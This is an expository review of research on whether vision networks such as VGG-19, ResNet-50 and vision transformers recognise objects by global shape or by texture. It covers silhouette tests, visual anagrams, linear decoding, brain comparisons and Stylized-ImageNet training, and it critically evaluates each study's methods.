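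A convolutional network could easily learn to recognise parts but not their arrangement, because many networks average each feature map before they compute the class scores. If one filter in the last layer responds to ears and another to paws, moving an ear from the head to the belly hardly changes either average. The arrangement can affect the answer only if other filters have receptive fields wide enough to cover several parts and have learned to respond to how those parts are arranged. Training on ImageNet does little to produce such filters, because the dataset contains no jumbled cats labelled "not a cat".

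The experiments with shuffled tiles could not show whether networks recognise parts or their arrangement, because shuffling also cuts through contours and adds false edges. A cleaner test changes only the arrangement or only the parts.

### Scrambled parts and serrated edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran several other tests before such a test. They gave AlexNet and VGG-19 pictures that people named easily, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000 labels. The table shows the results for VGG-19, which did better than AlexNet, along with those for two sets of altered silhouettes.

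| Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 |
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes with the parts scrambled | 5 of 6 |
| Black silhouettes with serrated edges | 0 of 6 |

VGG-19 had the texture's label in its top five for only 7 of the 40 texture-filled silhouettes, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. For most of the images, it recognised neither the shape nor the texture. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), a later paper from the same line of research, says the networks classified these images by texture, but the original results don't support so strong a claim. The clearer pattern was that VGG-19 had the correct shape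 in its top five for 7 of the 20 artefacts but only 1 of the 20 animals.

The results for silhouettes and outlines are also hard to reconcile with a general grasp of shape. When Baker and colleagues traced the outlines of their earlier silhouettes, VGG-19's total fell from 20 to 3, although the contours were the same. VGG-19's five best guesses included "envelope" for 19 drawings in the main outline set, presumably because envelopes are white with thin dark lines.

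Some of VGG-19's mistakes led Baker and colleagues to propose that the network recognises short stretches of contour but not how they fit together. One silhouette showed a simplified bear with mostly straight edges. People saw a bear, while VGG-19's guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch, which have straight edges but are not shaped like bears. The proposal would also explain the results for artefacts, since a hammer is immediately identifiable by its claw, whereas many animals differ mainly in their proportions.

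To test the idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two new versions of each. In one they cut the object up and rearranged the parts. In the other they kept the overall form and gave it a sawtooth edge. The network still recognised five of the scrambled objects, and for the sixth, a shirt, it offered "sweatshirt". It recognised none of the serrated ones. People did the opposite. After one second's viewing, ten of them named 28% of the scrambled objects on average, and another ten named 92% of the serrated ones. (The running text of the paper gives 23% for the scrambled objects, but its abstract and its results for the individual objects give 28%.)

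The reversal is striking, but it rests on six pictures and one network, and the network had five guesses where people had one. Scrambling also had some effect, as the network gave the correct label a probability 2.3 times higher when the object was intact. The serrated edges may have added misleading information as well as removing useful information. VGG-19 often answered with poodles and curly-coated retrievers, possibly because the serrations resembled curly fur. The experiment shows that VGG-19 can often recognise objects whose parts are wrongly arranged, but this is not enough to support the authors' conclusion that such networks do not appear to represent global shape at all.

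VGG-19 had access to information about where the parts were, so a lack of that information cannot explain its results. The network does not average its feature maps at the end, and its final layers have separate weights for each position.

### Flipping half an animal

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) made a gentler change. They cut the silhouette of an animal across the middle, mirrored the lower half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. A bear facing left then has its front legs under its rump. This preserves nearly all the local contours, and the picture still looks like one solid object. The researchers call these silhouettes "Frankensteins", according to York University, where Elder works.

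According to Jarvers and Neumann, people recognised the Frankensteins less accurately than the intact silhouettes, while the networks did equally well on both. This held for a ResNet trained on stylised images to favour shape, for a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain, and for vision transformers. When Baker and Elder moved the two halves apart instead of flipping one, both people and networks did worse. Moving the halves apart adds a new local feature, the straight edge of the cut, and the local-contour hypothesis predicts that this kind of change would make the networks do worse.

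Turning the pictures upside down made the intact silhouettes harder to recognise for both people and networks. For people, it had less effect on the Frankensteins. This would be expected if inversion hurts people's recognition partly by disrupting an animal's familiar overall form, which the Frankensteins had already lost. Inversion affected the networks equally whether or not the silhouette was intact.

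*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, a 2025 study, objects that the flip does little to symmetrical shapes. The lower half of a frog seen from above looks much the same in a mirror, so its Frankenstein is nearly the original frog. The study adds that plain black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Both points limit what the test can detect, but they can't explain why people and networks differed, because people saw the same silhouettes and did get worse.

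Jarvers and Neumann raise the more serious worry that the networks learned from photographs, not silhouettes. A network might use both contours and arrangement in photographs, while only its contour features still work on a solid black shape. In that case, the flip's lack of effect would not show how the network recognises a photographed bear.

An earlier experiment from Baker's group, which Jarvers and Neumann also describe, partly addresses this worry by training networks on the simple shapes themselves. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them to tell circles from squares. The networks then classified a circle built from tiny corners as a square. Training on circles and squares made of more varied elements, such as crosses and tildes, corrected this mistake. But the networks then classified broken circles and squares just like whole ones, and their accuracy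 was close to chance when the elements were short lines at random angles. The researchers concluded that the networks had switched to a slightly larger local cue, whether the direction of the contour stays constant or gradually turns.

### Two animals from sixteen tiles

Fenil Doshi and three colleagues at Harvard University wanted a test that avoids both silhouettes and symmetry. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles in different orders. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

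Cutting up a picture of a wolf would never produce an elephant, so the researchers used a diffusion model to create both at once. A diffusion model is an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network looks at the current image and a written description of the desired picture, and estimates which part of the image is noise. Doshi and colleagues had it make two estimates per step, one for the image as it stood and one for the image with its tiles rearranged:

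$$\epsilon^{(1)} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_1), \qquad \epsilon^{(2)} = \epsilon_\theta(\Pi z_t, t, c_2), \qquad \epsilon_t = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\epsilon^{(2)}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the image at step $t$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the descriptions of the two animals, $\Pi$ rearranges the tiles and $\Pi^{-1}$ puts them back. (The published formula has the first description in both estimates, which must be a slip, since both orders would then show the same animal.) The program uses the combined estimate $\epsilon_t$ to remove a little noise and repeats the process. Each step pushes the image towards a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other, until the same tiles form both animals. All the descriptions specified simple black paint on a grey background, so that the surface would not reveal the animal.

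The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network earns a point for a pair only if it names both animals. If $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the correct animals, and $f$ is the network's answer, the Configural Shape Score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

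Random guessing among nine animals gets both pictures right in 1 pair out of 81, or 1.2%. A network that used only which tiles were present, and not their order, would give the same answer to both pictures. It would therefore score zero, even if it classified half of the individual pictures correctly.

Across 86 trained networks, the scores ran from near chance to close to the human level. The table gives some of them.

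| Network | Kind and training | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets | Convolutional, small patches only | 1.4–5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, ImageNet labels | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, ImageNet labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, images without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8 |

The researchers measured human performance by showing people each picture for three quarters of a second, then half a second of visual noise, and asking them to pick one of nine icons. The paper shows the result as a line on a chart but doesn't give the number.

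ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network are transformers of the same size and about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but ViT-B/16 solves 17 of the 72 pairs and SigLIP solves 56. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network registers arrangement. The comparison is not perfectly even, because SigLIP matched each picture to written category names, while ViT-B/16 had to answer through ImageNet's labels. That difference can't explain the whole gap, though, since EVA-CLIP also answered through ImageNet labels and did just as well as SigLIP.

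A network might still score well by using only the borders between tiles. Where two tiles meet, their lines can join into a new contour, and a sufficiently distinctive one could identify the animal without the rest of the image. Doshi and colleagues cite the BagNets as evidence against this. These networks can detect such joins but can't detect anything wider than 33 pixels, and they score close to chance, so very small features are not enough. A network could still recognise a whole muzzle where two tiles meet, at a scale of perhaps 80 pixels, without registering where the muzzle lies in relation to the legs. A high score therefore shows that a network combines information over more than 33 pixels, but not that it recognises the animal as a whole.

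The matching also has a small flaw. The pictures are 256 pixels wide, and the researchers crop each to the central 224 pixels before showing it to a network. If they don't shrink the picture first, the crop trims the outer tiles, which differ between the two orders, so the cropped pictures no longer contain exactly the same material. The BagNets' poor results suggest that this difference is of little help to a network. The small number of pairs is not a problem either, since the networks rank in almost the same order on a set of 1,440 new and old pairs ($r = 0.99$).

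### A higher shape bias without better arrangement

Training that raises the shape-bias score mostly does not raise the Configural Shape Score, which suggests that cue-conflict tests do not measure this ability. Doshi and colleagues looked at three methods: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and a form of pruning that lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals. All three raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on anagram performance.

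*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, compared a network's internal activity for a photograph with its activity for altered copies. Its index is high if the activity stays the same when the photograph is shifted, rotated or resized, but changes when its tiles are shuffled. The stylised training that raises ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% raised the index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Pruning raised shape bias by 0.47 and lowered the index by 0.05. Unlike the anagram test, this index doesn't depend on the network's answers, so the two results support each other.

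Part of the reason is that the shape-bias score is only a ratio, as Kim and colleagues objected. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network Models*, found that an AlexNet with random weights has a shape bias of 0.466, although it gives the shape category for only 5.75% of cue-conflict images, which is about chance. They therefore corrected the score by multiplying shape bias by shape accuracy and taking the square root, which lowers this network's score to 0.164. In over 100 trained networks, they found that higher shape bias came at least as much from weaker texture recognition as from stronger shape recognition.

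The anagram study used this corrected score and found a correlation of 0.64 with the Configural Shape Score across 86 networks, so one score accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variance in the other. The rest could be explained if networks can score well on cue-conflict images by recognising local shape. For example, a network can classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat because it has recognised the contour of an ear.

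### How distant tiles come together

In a transformer, researchers can trace where in the network the arrangement starts to matter. The transformer DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and processes them in a series of blocks. In each block, a calculation called attention updates the representation of each patch with information from the others. An extra entry, the class token, collects information for the final answer.

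Doshi and colleagues restricted this exchange in one block at a time. Each patch could gather information only from patches within one or two steps of it on the grid in one condition, and only from patches further away in the other. The class token could still gather information from every patch. Restricting a middle block to nearby patches changed the class token substantially and sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score. The same restriction had a smaller effect in early and late blocks. Excluding nearby patches had almost no effect in any block. The researchers infer that DINOv2 first processes patches locally, then uses information from distant patches to reinterpret them in its middle blocks.

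However, the two conditions don't remove equal amounts of information. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a patch in the middle of the grid, counting the patch itself. The first condition therefore cuts such a patch off from about 95% of the image, and the second from only 5%. A fairer comparison would limit each patch to 13 distant ones. The amount removed was the same in every block, though, so it can't explain why the damage was greatest in the middle blocks. The "distant" patches also include some that are only three steps, or 42 pixels, away.

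The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did, which fits its lower score of 24%. Changing how it encodes position raised that score. A transformer has no built-in information about where its patches came from, so designers add a code for position. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the grid. Versions that encode how far apart two patches are scored between 39% and 53%, although they were also trained on labels. If the models were otherwise trained alike, both design and training affect the score.

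A second analysis also covered networks without attention. The researchers compared internal activity for three kinds of picture pairs: the same tiles forming different animals, different tiles forming the same animal, and different tiles forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, sharing tiles made two pictures similar. Just past the middle of the network, showing the same animal began to increase similarity, and by the end sharing tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, pairs with the same tiles remained the most similar up to the last layer. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add in *When Models See Wholes* that the high-scoring networks preserve information about position into their deeper layers, while distant context changes how they represent each part.

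Networks without attention can also be sensitive to arrangement. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports such sensitivity in networks trained on faces, where the positions of the eyes and mouth help to tell people apart. The paper compares this with the positions of the windows in a house, which are of little use for deciding that it is a house. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* reports that simple feedforward networks can learn to join separate fragments into a contour. ImageNet networks may therefore score low partly because their task seldom requires them to keep track of where things are.

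### Contours and shading inside the outline

Silhouettes and outline drawings also leave out much of an object's shape, including edges inside the outline, such as where a leg passes in front of a belly, and the shading that shows how a surface curves. Style transfer can't preserve these cues cleanly because it carries over the original surface as well. Cutler, Baumel, senior author Baker and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* by using computer models of 100 objects in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones.

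They rendered each object in white from twelve directions, so that only shading and shadows varied across its surface. They then multiplied each rendering by a photographed texture to produce, for instance, an elephant with the surface of a butterfly, still shaded like a solid elephant. For a flat version, they multiplied the texture by a plain silhouette instead. Each version had 120,000 images, all with plain black backgrounds.

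On average, five networks named the shape of 35% of the flat images and 46% of the shaded ones, while their texture answers fell from 27% to 19%. Their average shape bias rose from 56% to 70%. People asked to name the shape were right for 87% of flat images and 92% of shaded ones. The networks' lack of such an instruction can't explain their lower score on the flat images, because they would have reached only about 62% even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape. Earlier tests with flat textures therefore underestimated how well networks use shape, but not by enough to account for the difference between networks and people.

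Cutler and colleagues then tested how people and networks use shading. An elephant's outline is easy to recognise from the front or side but not from behind, so a viewer who can infer solid form from shading should benefit most from it in unusual views. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% for unusual views and left it at 95% for familiar ones. The networks gained more in familiar views (12 percentage points) than in unusual ones (8 points). The researchers conclude that people use shading to infer three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that may have appeared in their training data.

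The results for people are less decisive than those for the networks, because people already scored 95% on familiar views and had almost no room to improve. The networks had plenty of room to improve in both cases, yet they gained less where solid form should have helped most.

Cutler and colleagues also retrained one of the networks, a vision transformer, to name these objects by shape. They changed only the weights of its last layer, so it could use only the features it already computed. After training on shaded images from all directions, it correctly named 97.7% of the shaded images and 83.4% of the flat ones, which it had not trained on. This suggests that the network already had much of the shape information it needed but had given it too little weight. However, the training and test images showed the same 100 objects, ten per category, so the network could have succeeded by learning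 those particular objects. Testing it on other elephants and mugs would show whether it had learned anything more general about their shapes.

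## Shape information inside networks that answer by texture

The vision transformer that Cutler and colleagues retrained suggests that a network's answer can be a poor guide to its internal activity. A network may answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin while many of its units still respond to the cat's shape. Researchers look for this shape information with linear decoding, which Gatys and colleagues had used earlier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19.

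### How linear decoding works

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, shows it a set of images and records the activity of one layer. Each image $x$ then has a list of numbers $h(x)$. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the list has 7 × 7 × 2,048 entries, or about 100,000. A program then trains a simple classifier, the decoder, to predict a label from this list. For each category $c$, the decoder learns a set of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and computes the score

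$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c.$$

The decoder's answer is the category with the highest score. Training changes only the decoder's weights. The researcher trains one decoder to identify shape, using the shape categories as labels, and a second to identify texture, using the same activity but with the texture categories as labels. The researcher then tests both decoders on images that were not in their training set.

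The decoder is limited to weighted sums because a more powerful one could learn to recognise cats from the raw pixels, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

A property can be easy to decode even if it has little effect on the network's overall activity. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 10 for elephant skin and 0 for a clock texture, and the second is 1 for a cat shape and 0 for a car shape. A cat with elephant skin then produces the activity (10, 1). This is at distance 1 from a car with elephant skin (10, 0) and 10 from a cat with a clock texture (0, 1), so a nearest-neighbour test would match it to the car, which has the same texture. But a decoder that used only the second unit would classify every shape correctly.

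### Decoding the cue-conflict images

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith applied the method to AlexNet and ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used the 1,200 cue-conflict images from Geirhos's study. Random guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25% accuracy. The table compares the decoders' accuracy at the last convolutional layer with the networks' own classifications of the same kind of image.

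| Network | Shape, decoded (%) | Texture, decoded (%) | Shape, network's answer (%) | Texture, network's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 15.7 | 44.9 |

Both networks chose the texture category more often than the shape category, but the decoders recovered the shape for at least about two thirds of the images.

Part of the gap between decoder and answer reflects an advantage the decoders had, rather than shape information that the network didn't use. The decoders were trained on hundreds of cue-conflict images, whereas the networks were trained only on photographs and had to answer through ImageNet's labels. That advantage should also help with texture, and the decoder for ResNet-50 did identify the texture 1.8 times as often as the network. The ratio for shape was 4.2, so the decoders' extra training alone is unlikely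 to explain the result.

The comparison between shape and texture is less secure, because the test was probably easier for shape. Each category has ten object photographs and three texture pictures, and in each of five rounds the researchers held back one of each for testing. The test sets contained about 40% of the images, which matches the share made from either a held-back photograph or a held-back texture picture ($1 - \tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$). If the test sets included all of those images, about three quarters of the test images used an object photograph that also appeared in training, repainted with another texture picture, but only about a sixth used a texture picture that appeared in training. This imbalance may partly explain AlexNet's lead for shape, but it would have worked against ResNet-50's lead for texture.

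Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also classified each image by its five nearest neighbours among the feature vectors of a slightly different ResNet-50, leaving out neighbours made from the same source pictures. This gave the texture category for 60.5% of images and the shape category for 4.3%. ResNet-50 therefore resembles the example with two units, in that a decoder can find the shape but texture dominates the overall similarity between images.

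In both networks, shape became harder to decode after the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 averages each feature map at that point, reducing the 100,000 numbers to 2,048. Some loss is almost inevitable because an average is a weighted sum, so a decoder given the full maps can do anything a decoder given the averages can, but not the reverse. The loss in AlexNet is more informative. Its final layers have separate weights for every position and could have preserved the shape information, but shape became harder to decode through these layers and texture became easier.

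### What a successful decoder does not prove

A successful decoder shows only that some weighted sum of the activity separates the categories, not that the network learned to represent them. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) demonstrated this by decoding from networks with random weights. Some of the images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counted as shape and the small one as texture. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, decoders identified the large and small letters each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%. Random filters still respond differently to different patterns, and thousands of their responses together preserve much of the image. ImageNet training may therefore account for only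 part of the 66% and 78% decoding results for the cue-conflict images, and a comparison with an untrained network would help show how much.

Successful decoding does not prove that the network uses the information, either. Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently. Training generally made the named property easier to decode and the others harder. But decoders could still identify the other two properties more often than chance, even though those properties were useless for the task.

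Experiments with the same pictures tested what a network retains when two properties predict the label equally well. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the labels from either shape or colour. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture. The less decodable property was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

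This order (colour, then shape, then texture) also matched how easily each property could be decoded from the untrained networks, so the properties that were easiest to extract before training had an advantage. ImageNet networks seem to follow the reverse order, so the convolutional design alone evidently doesn't put texture first. The images probably explain the difference, because colour perfectly predicted the label of each artificial object, which it rarely does in ImageNet.

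Ease of extraction can even outweigh reliability. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network without convolutional filters 32 binary digits as input. Half of the digits carried an easy feature that a weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that no weighted sum can extract, like the question of whether exactly one of two digits is 1. The hard feature agreed with the correct label 90% of the time. When the easy feature agreed with it only 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy one. If the two features err independently, the hard one is right in

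$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

of the cases where they disagree, so the network was following the worse guide.

Here, decoders could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network used it, and more powerful decoders did little better. A successful decoder therefore reveals less about a network's behaviour when the property is easy to extract from the input, because even random networks preserve such properties.

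### How many units, and when

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a network's activity depends on each cue. They repainted photographs of single objects with five textures each, then formed two kinds of pairs. A shape pair was the same photograph with two different textures, and a texture pair was two photographs from different categories with the same texture. If a unit responds to shape, its activity for one member of a shape pair should predict its activity for the other. They measured this by the correlation between the unit's activities $a_n$ and $b_n$ for the two members of pair $n$, where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over all pairs:

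$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})(b_n - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_n (b_n - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

They summed the correlations over all units, separately for shape pairs and texture pairs, then used a softmax with a fixed baseline to convert the two totals into shares of the layer's 2,048 units. They counted the remaining units as responding to something else.

| Network and training | Shape units | Texture units |
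|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, both, then ImageNet alone | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

These numbers are estimates based on softmax shares, not counts of individual units. The method assigns 276 shape units to a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, even though that network can't detect an object's outline. A softmax never gives a share of zero, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline. The differences between networks are more meaningful. ResNet-50 has only 73 more shape units than the BagNet when trained on ImageNet, but 260 more when trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

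Applying the method to each layer supports the decoding result for AlexNet. The share of shape units fell from 21.7% after the last convolutional layer to 18.0% two layers later, while the share of texture units rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. In an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the shape share was about the same at both points (25.4% and 26.0%). AlexNet's final layers can therefore preserve shape information when the training images make texture useless.

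Islam and colleagues also trained a small decoder to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to the object. They scored it by the area that the predicted and true regions share, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. The decoder scored 79.8 with a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 82.2 when they trained the whole network for this task, and 58.0 when the network had random weights. Learning to label photographs thus produced about 90% of the gain over random weights that training for the task itself produced. After 10 of 90 passes through the training photographs, the score had reached 97% of its final value, or 89% of its total gain over the random network.

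But a decoder could find an object's region even if nothing in the network represented the object's outline as a whole. It could fill in the region of a cat, for example, by detecting fur at each position. On photographs repainted with other textures, the score for the ImageNet network was only 45.7, compared with 60.3 for a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The unfamiliar style may have contributed, but the low score also suggests that the ImageNet network's information about regions depended heavily on natural surfaces.

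The evidence that particular units specialise in shape is weak too. Islam and colleagues used a simpler decoder that scored 70.6 with the ImageNet network. When they switched off the 300 units most closely related to shape, the score fell to 61.6. Switching off 300 units from the leftover group lowered it almost as much, to 62.9. The network seems to spread information about an object's region over much of the layer. The experiment measured only the decoder's performance, so it doesn't show how switching off these units would change the network's classifications.

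### Texture-like activity in the brain

Several studies suggest that the parts of the brain that respond to objects do not represent shape more strongly than networks do, even though people classify cue-conflict images by shape.

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, synthesised images that contained the complex features of a photographed object in a scrambled arrangement. People could easily pick out the real object, but it did not stand out in brain scans of regions that respond selectively to categories of objects, or in the features of ImageNet networks. When the researchers weighted the brain responses differently for each image, the natural arrangement stood out more. The brain responses, like the networks' features, therefore contained some information about the arrangement, but it had little effect on overall similarity.

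*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar tendency in macaques. It describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, made while the monkeys viewed new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently.

*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024) used networks to predict brain activity. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object cut out from its background, and a synthetic texture with no recognisable object. For every pair of images, they calculated how much the brain responses differed and how much a network's activity differed. They then fitted a model to predict the brain differences from the network differences, and tested it on people and images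 not used in the fitting.

When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' activity for those photographs predicted brain responses only slightly better than the networks' activity for the textures did. All five network designs predicted brain responses best when people looked at the textures. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both are sensitive to texture. This conclusion is reasonable for the part of the brain response that networks can predict, but it leaves open what the rest represents. The textures also preserved only very fine patterns from the photographs, so simple properties such as colour and contrast may have produced much of the agreement between networks and brains.

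*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about human vision in general. It starts from the observation that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict brain activity better. This would be surprising if the agreement between networks and brains came from a shared way of recognising objects, but not if it came from features that even a mediocre network has.

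In much of this research, "texture-like" describes features whose arrangement matters little. These include surfaces such as fur, but also features as complex as an eye or a paw.

If the visual cortex mainly supplies features of this kind, the human preference for shape must come largely from how the brain selects and combines them. In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) proposes that the cortex extracts a general set of features, and that attention and the task determine which of them a person uses. The experiments with children fit this idea. The toys in the dax experiment looked the same whether or not the experimenter named them, so hearing a name must have changed how the children used what they saw.

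Still, the recordings from people can't show that the visual cortex has as little information about arrangement as ResNet-50. A brain scanner pools the activity of many thousands of neurons in each measurement, and an electrode on the scalp pools far more, so responses specific to one arrangement of parts may average out. Participants in Loke and colleagues' experiment also watched passively, seeing each image for a tenth of a second. If people extract shape mainly when they have to name something, such an experiment would miss that processing.

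## What in the training produces a preference for texture

A network may have information about an object's shape and still give more weight to its texture. For ResNet-50, training on photographs at least partly explains this preference. On the original cue-conflict images, Tartaglini and colleagues found that the trained network nearly always chose texture, while the same design with random weights chose shape slightly more often than texture. However, an untrained vision transformer favoured texture, so a design can favour texture even before training.

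The preference for texture could come from the training images, from how the training program presents them, or from the convolutional design, which might make textures easier to learn than outlines.

### ImageNet in the style of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference for texture came from the training images. Small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so a network has little need to learn outlines. They made Stylized-ImageNet so that patches would no longer be enough. A program repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline but has brushstrokes instead of fur, and the next lemur is in the style of a different painting, so the texture no longer indicates the category.

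The style-transfer method behind the cue-conflict images adjusts each picture over many steps, which would take far too long for more than a million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation). It runs the photograph and the painting through a convolutional network, then gives each of the photograph's feature maps the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's corresponding map. For map $i$ at position $k$, the new value is

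$$F'_{ik} = \sigma_i^{\text{painting}} \left( \frac{F_{ik} - \mu_i^{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{photo}}} \right) + \mu_i^{\text{painting}}.$$

A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. If a map has the values 1, 2 and 3 at three positions, and the painting's map has a mean of 10 and four times the spread, the new values are 6, 10 and 14. The strongest response is still at the third position, which is why outlines are preserved, but the overall strength of each feature now comes from the painting.

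Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which classify an image from small patches alone, to check that local patterns were no longer enough. The table shows how often the right label was among a network's five best guesses.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet (%) | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
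| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

With 9-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 10.0% on the stylised images, so fine texture is nearly useless there. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches can't detect the outline of a whole animal, yet it classified almost half of the stylised images correctly, probably because pieces of contour survive the repainting. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet therefore benefits from using shape, but some of that shape can be local.

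A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 81% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ImageNet. Its training also carried over to ordinary photographs, where its five best guesses included the right label for 82.6% of images. The ImageNet network's five best guesses included the right label for only 16.4% of the stylised images.

One worry is that the training images resemble the test images. Geirhos and colleagues used two different style-transfer methods partly for this reason, but both work by altering a network's feature statistics and spread the foreign texture over the background. The worry is less serious because Kim and colleagues found that three ResNet-50s whose training included images with conflicting cues showed a significantly higher shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, which involves no style transfer.

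Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their experiment shows that a convolutional network can learn to classify by shape when texture is useless, but this doesn't rule out a role for design, because the network might still favour texture whenever both cues work. The bias also doesn't seem specific to ImageNet, since their network trained on Open Images had a similar one.

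### Large letters made of small ones

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, tests whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. Its fairest test uses large letters made of small ones, a kind of figure that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. One task is to name the large letter (the shape), and the other is to name the small one (the texture). Both use the same 26 letter forms, so the tasks differ only in scale. Navon found that people recognize the large letter faster.

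The researchers made 3,250 figures, each a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, covering every such pair in five positions and at varying angles. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch, once to name the large letter and once to name the small one, on 5% to 100% of the training set. In the large-letter task, the test figures were made of small letters that had not appeared in training, so memorising combinations would not help. The small-letter task held back large letters in the same way.

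Both networks learned to name the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters, which confirms that recognising the large ones requires a wider view.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith ran the same comparison on the cue-conflict images. The result is harder to interpret there because nobody knows how much of each cue survives style transfer. They calculated that the people Geirhos and colleagues had told to answer by texture got only 14.2% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

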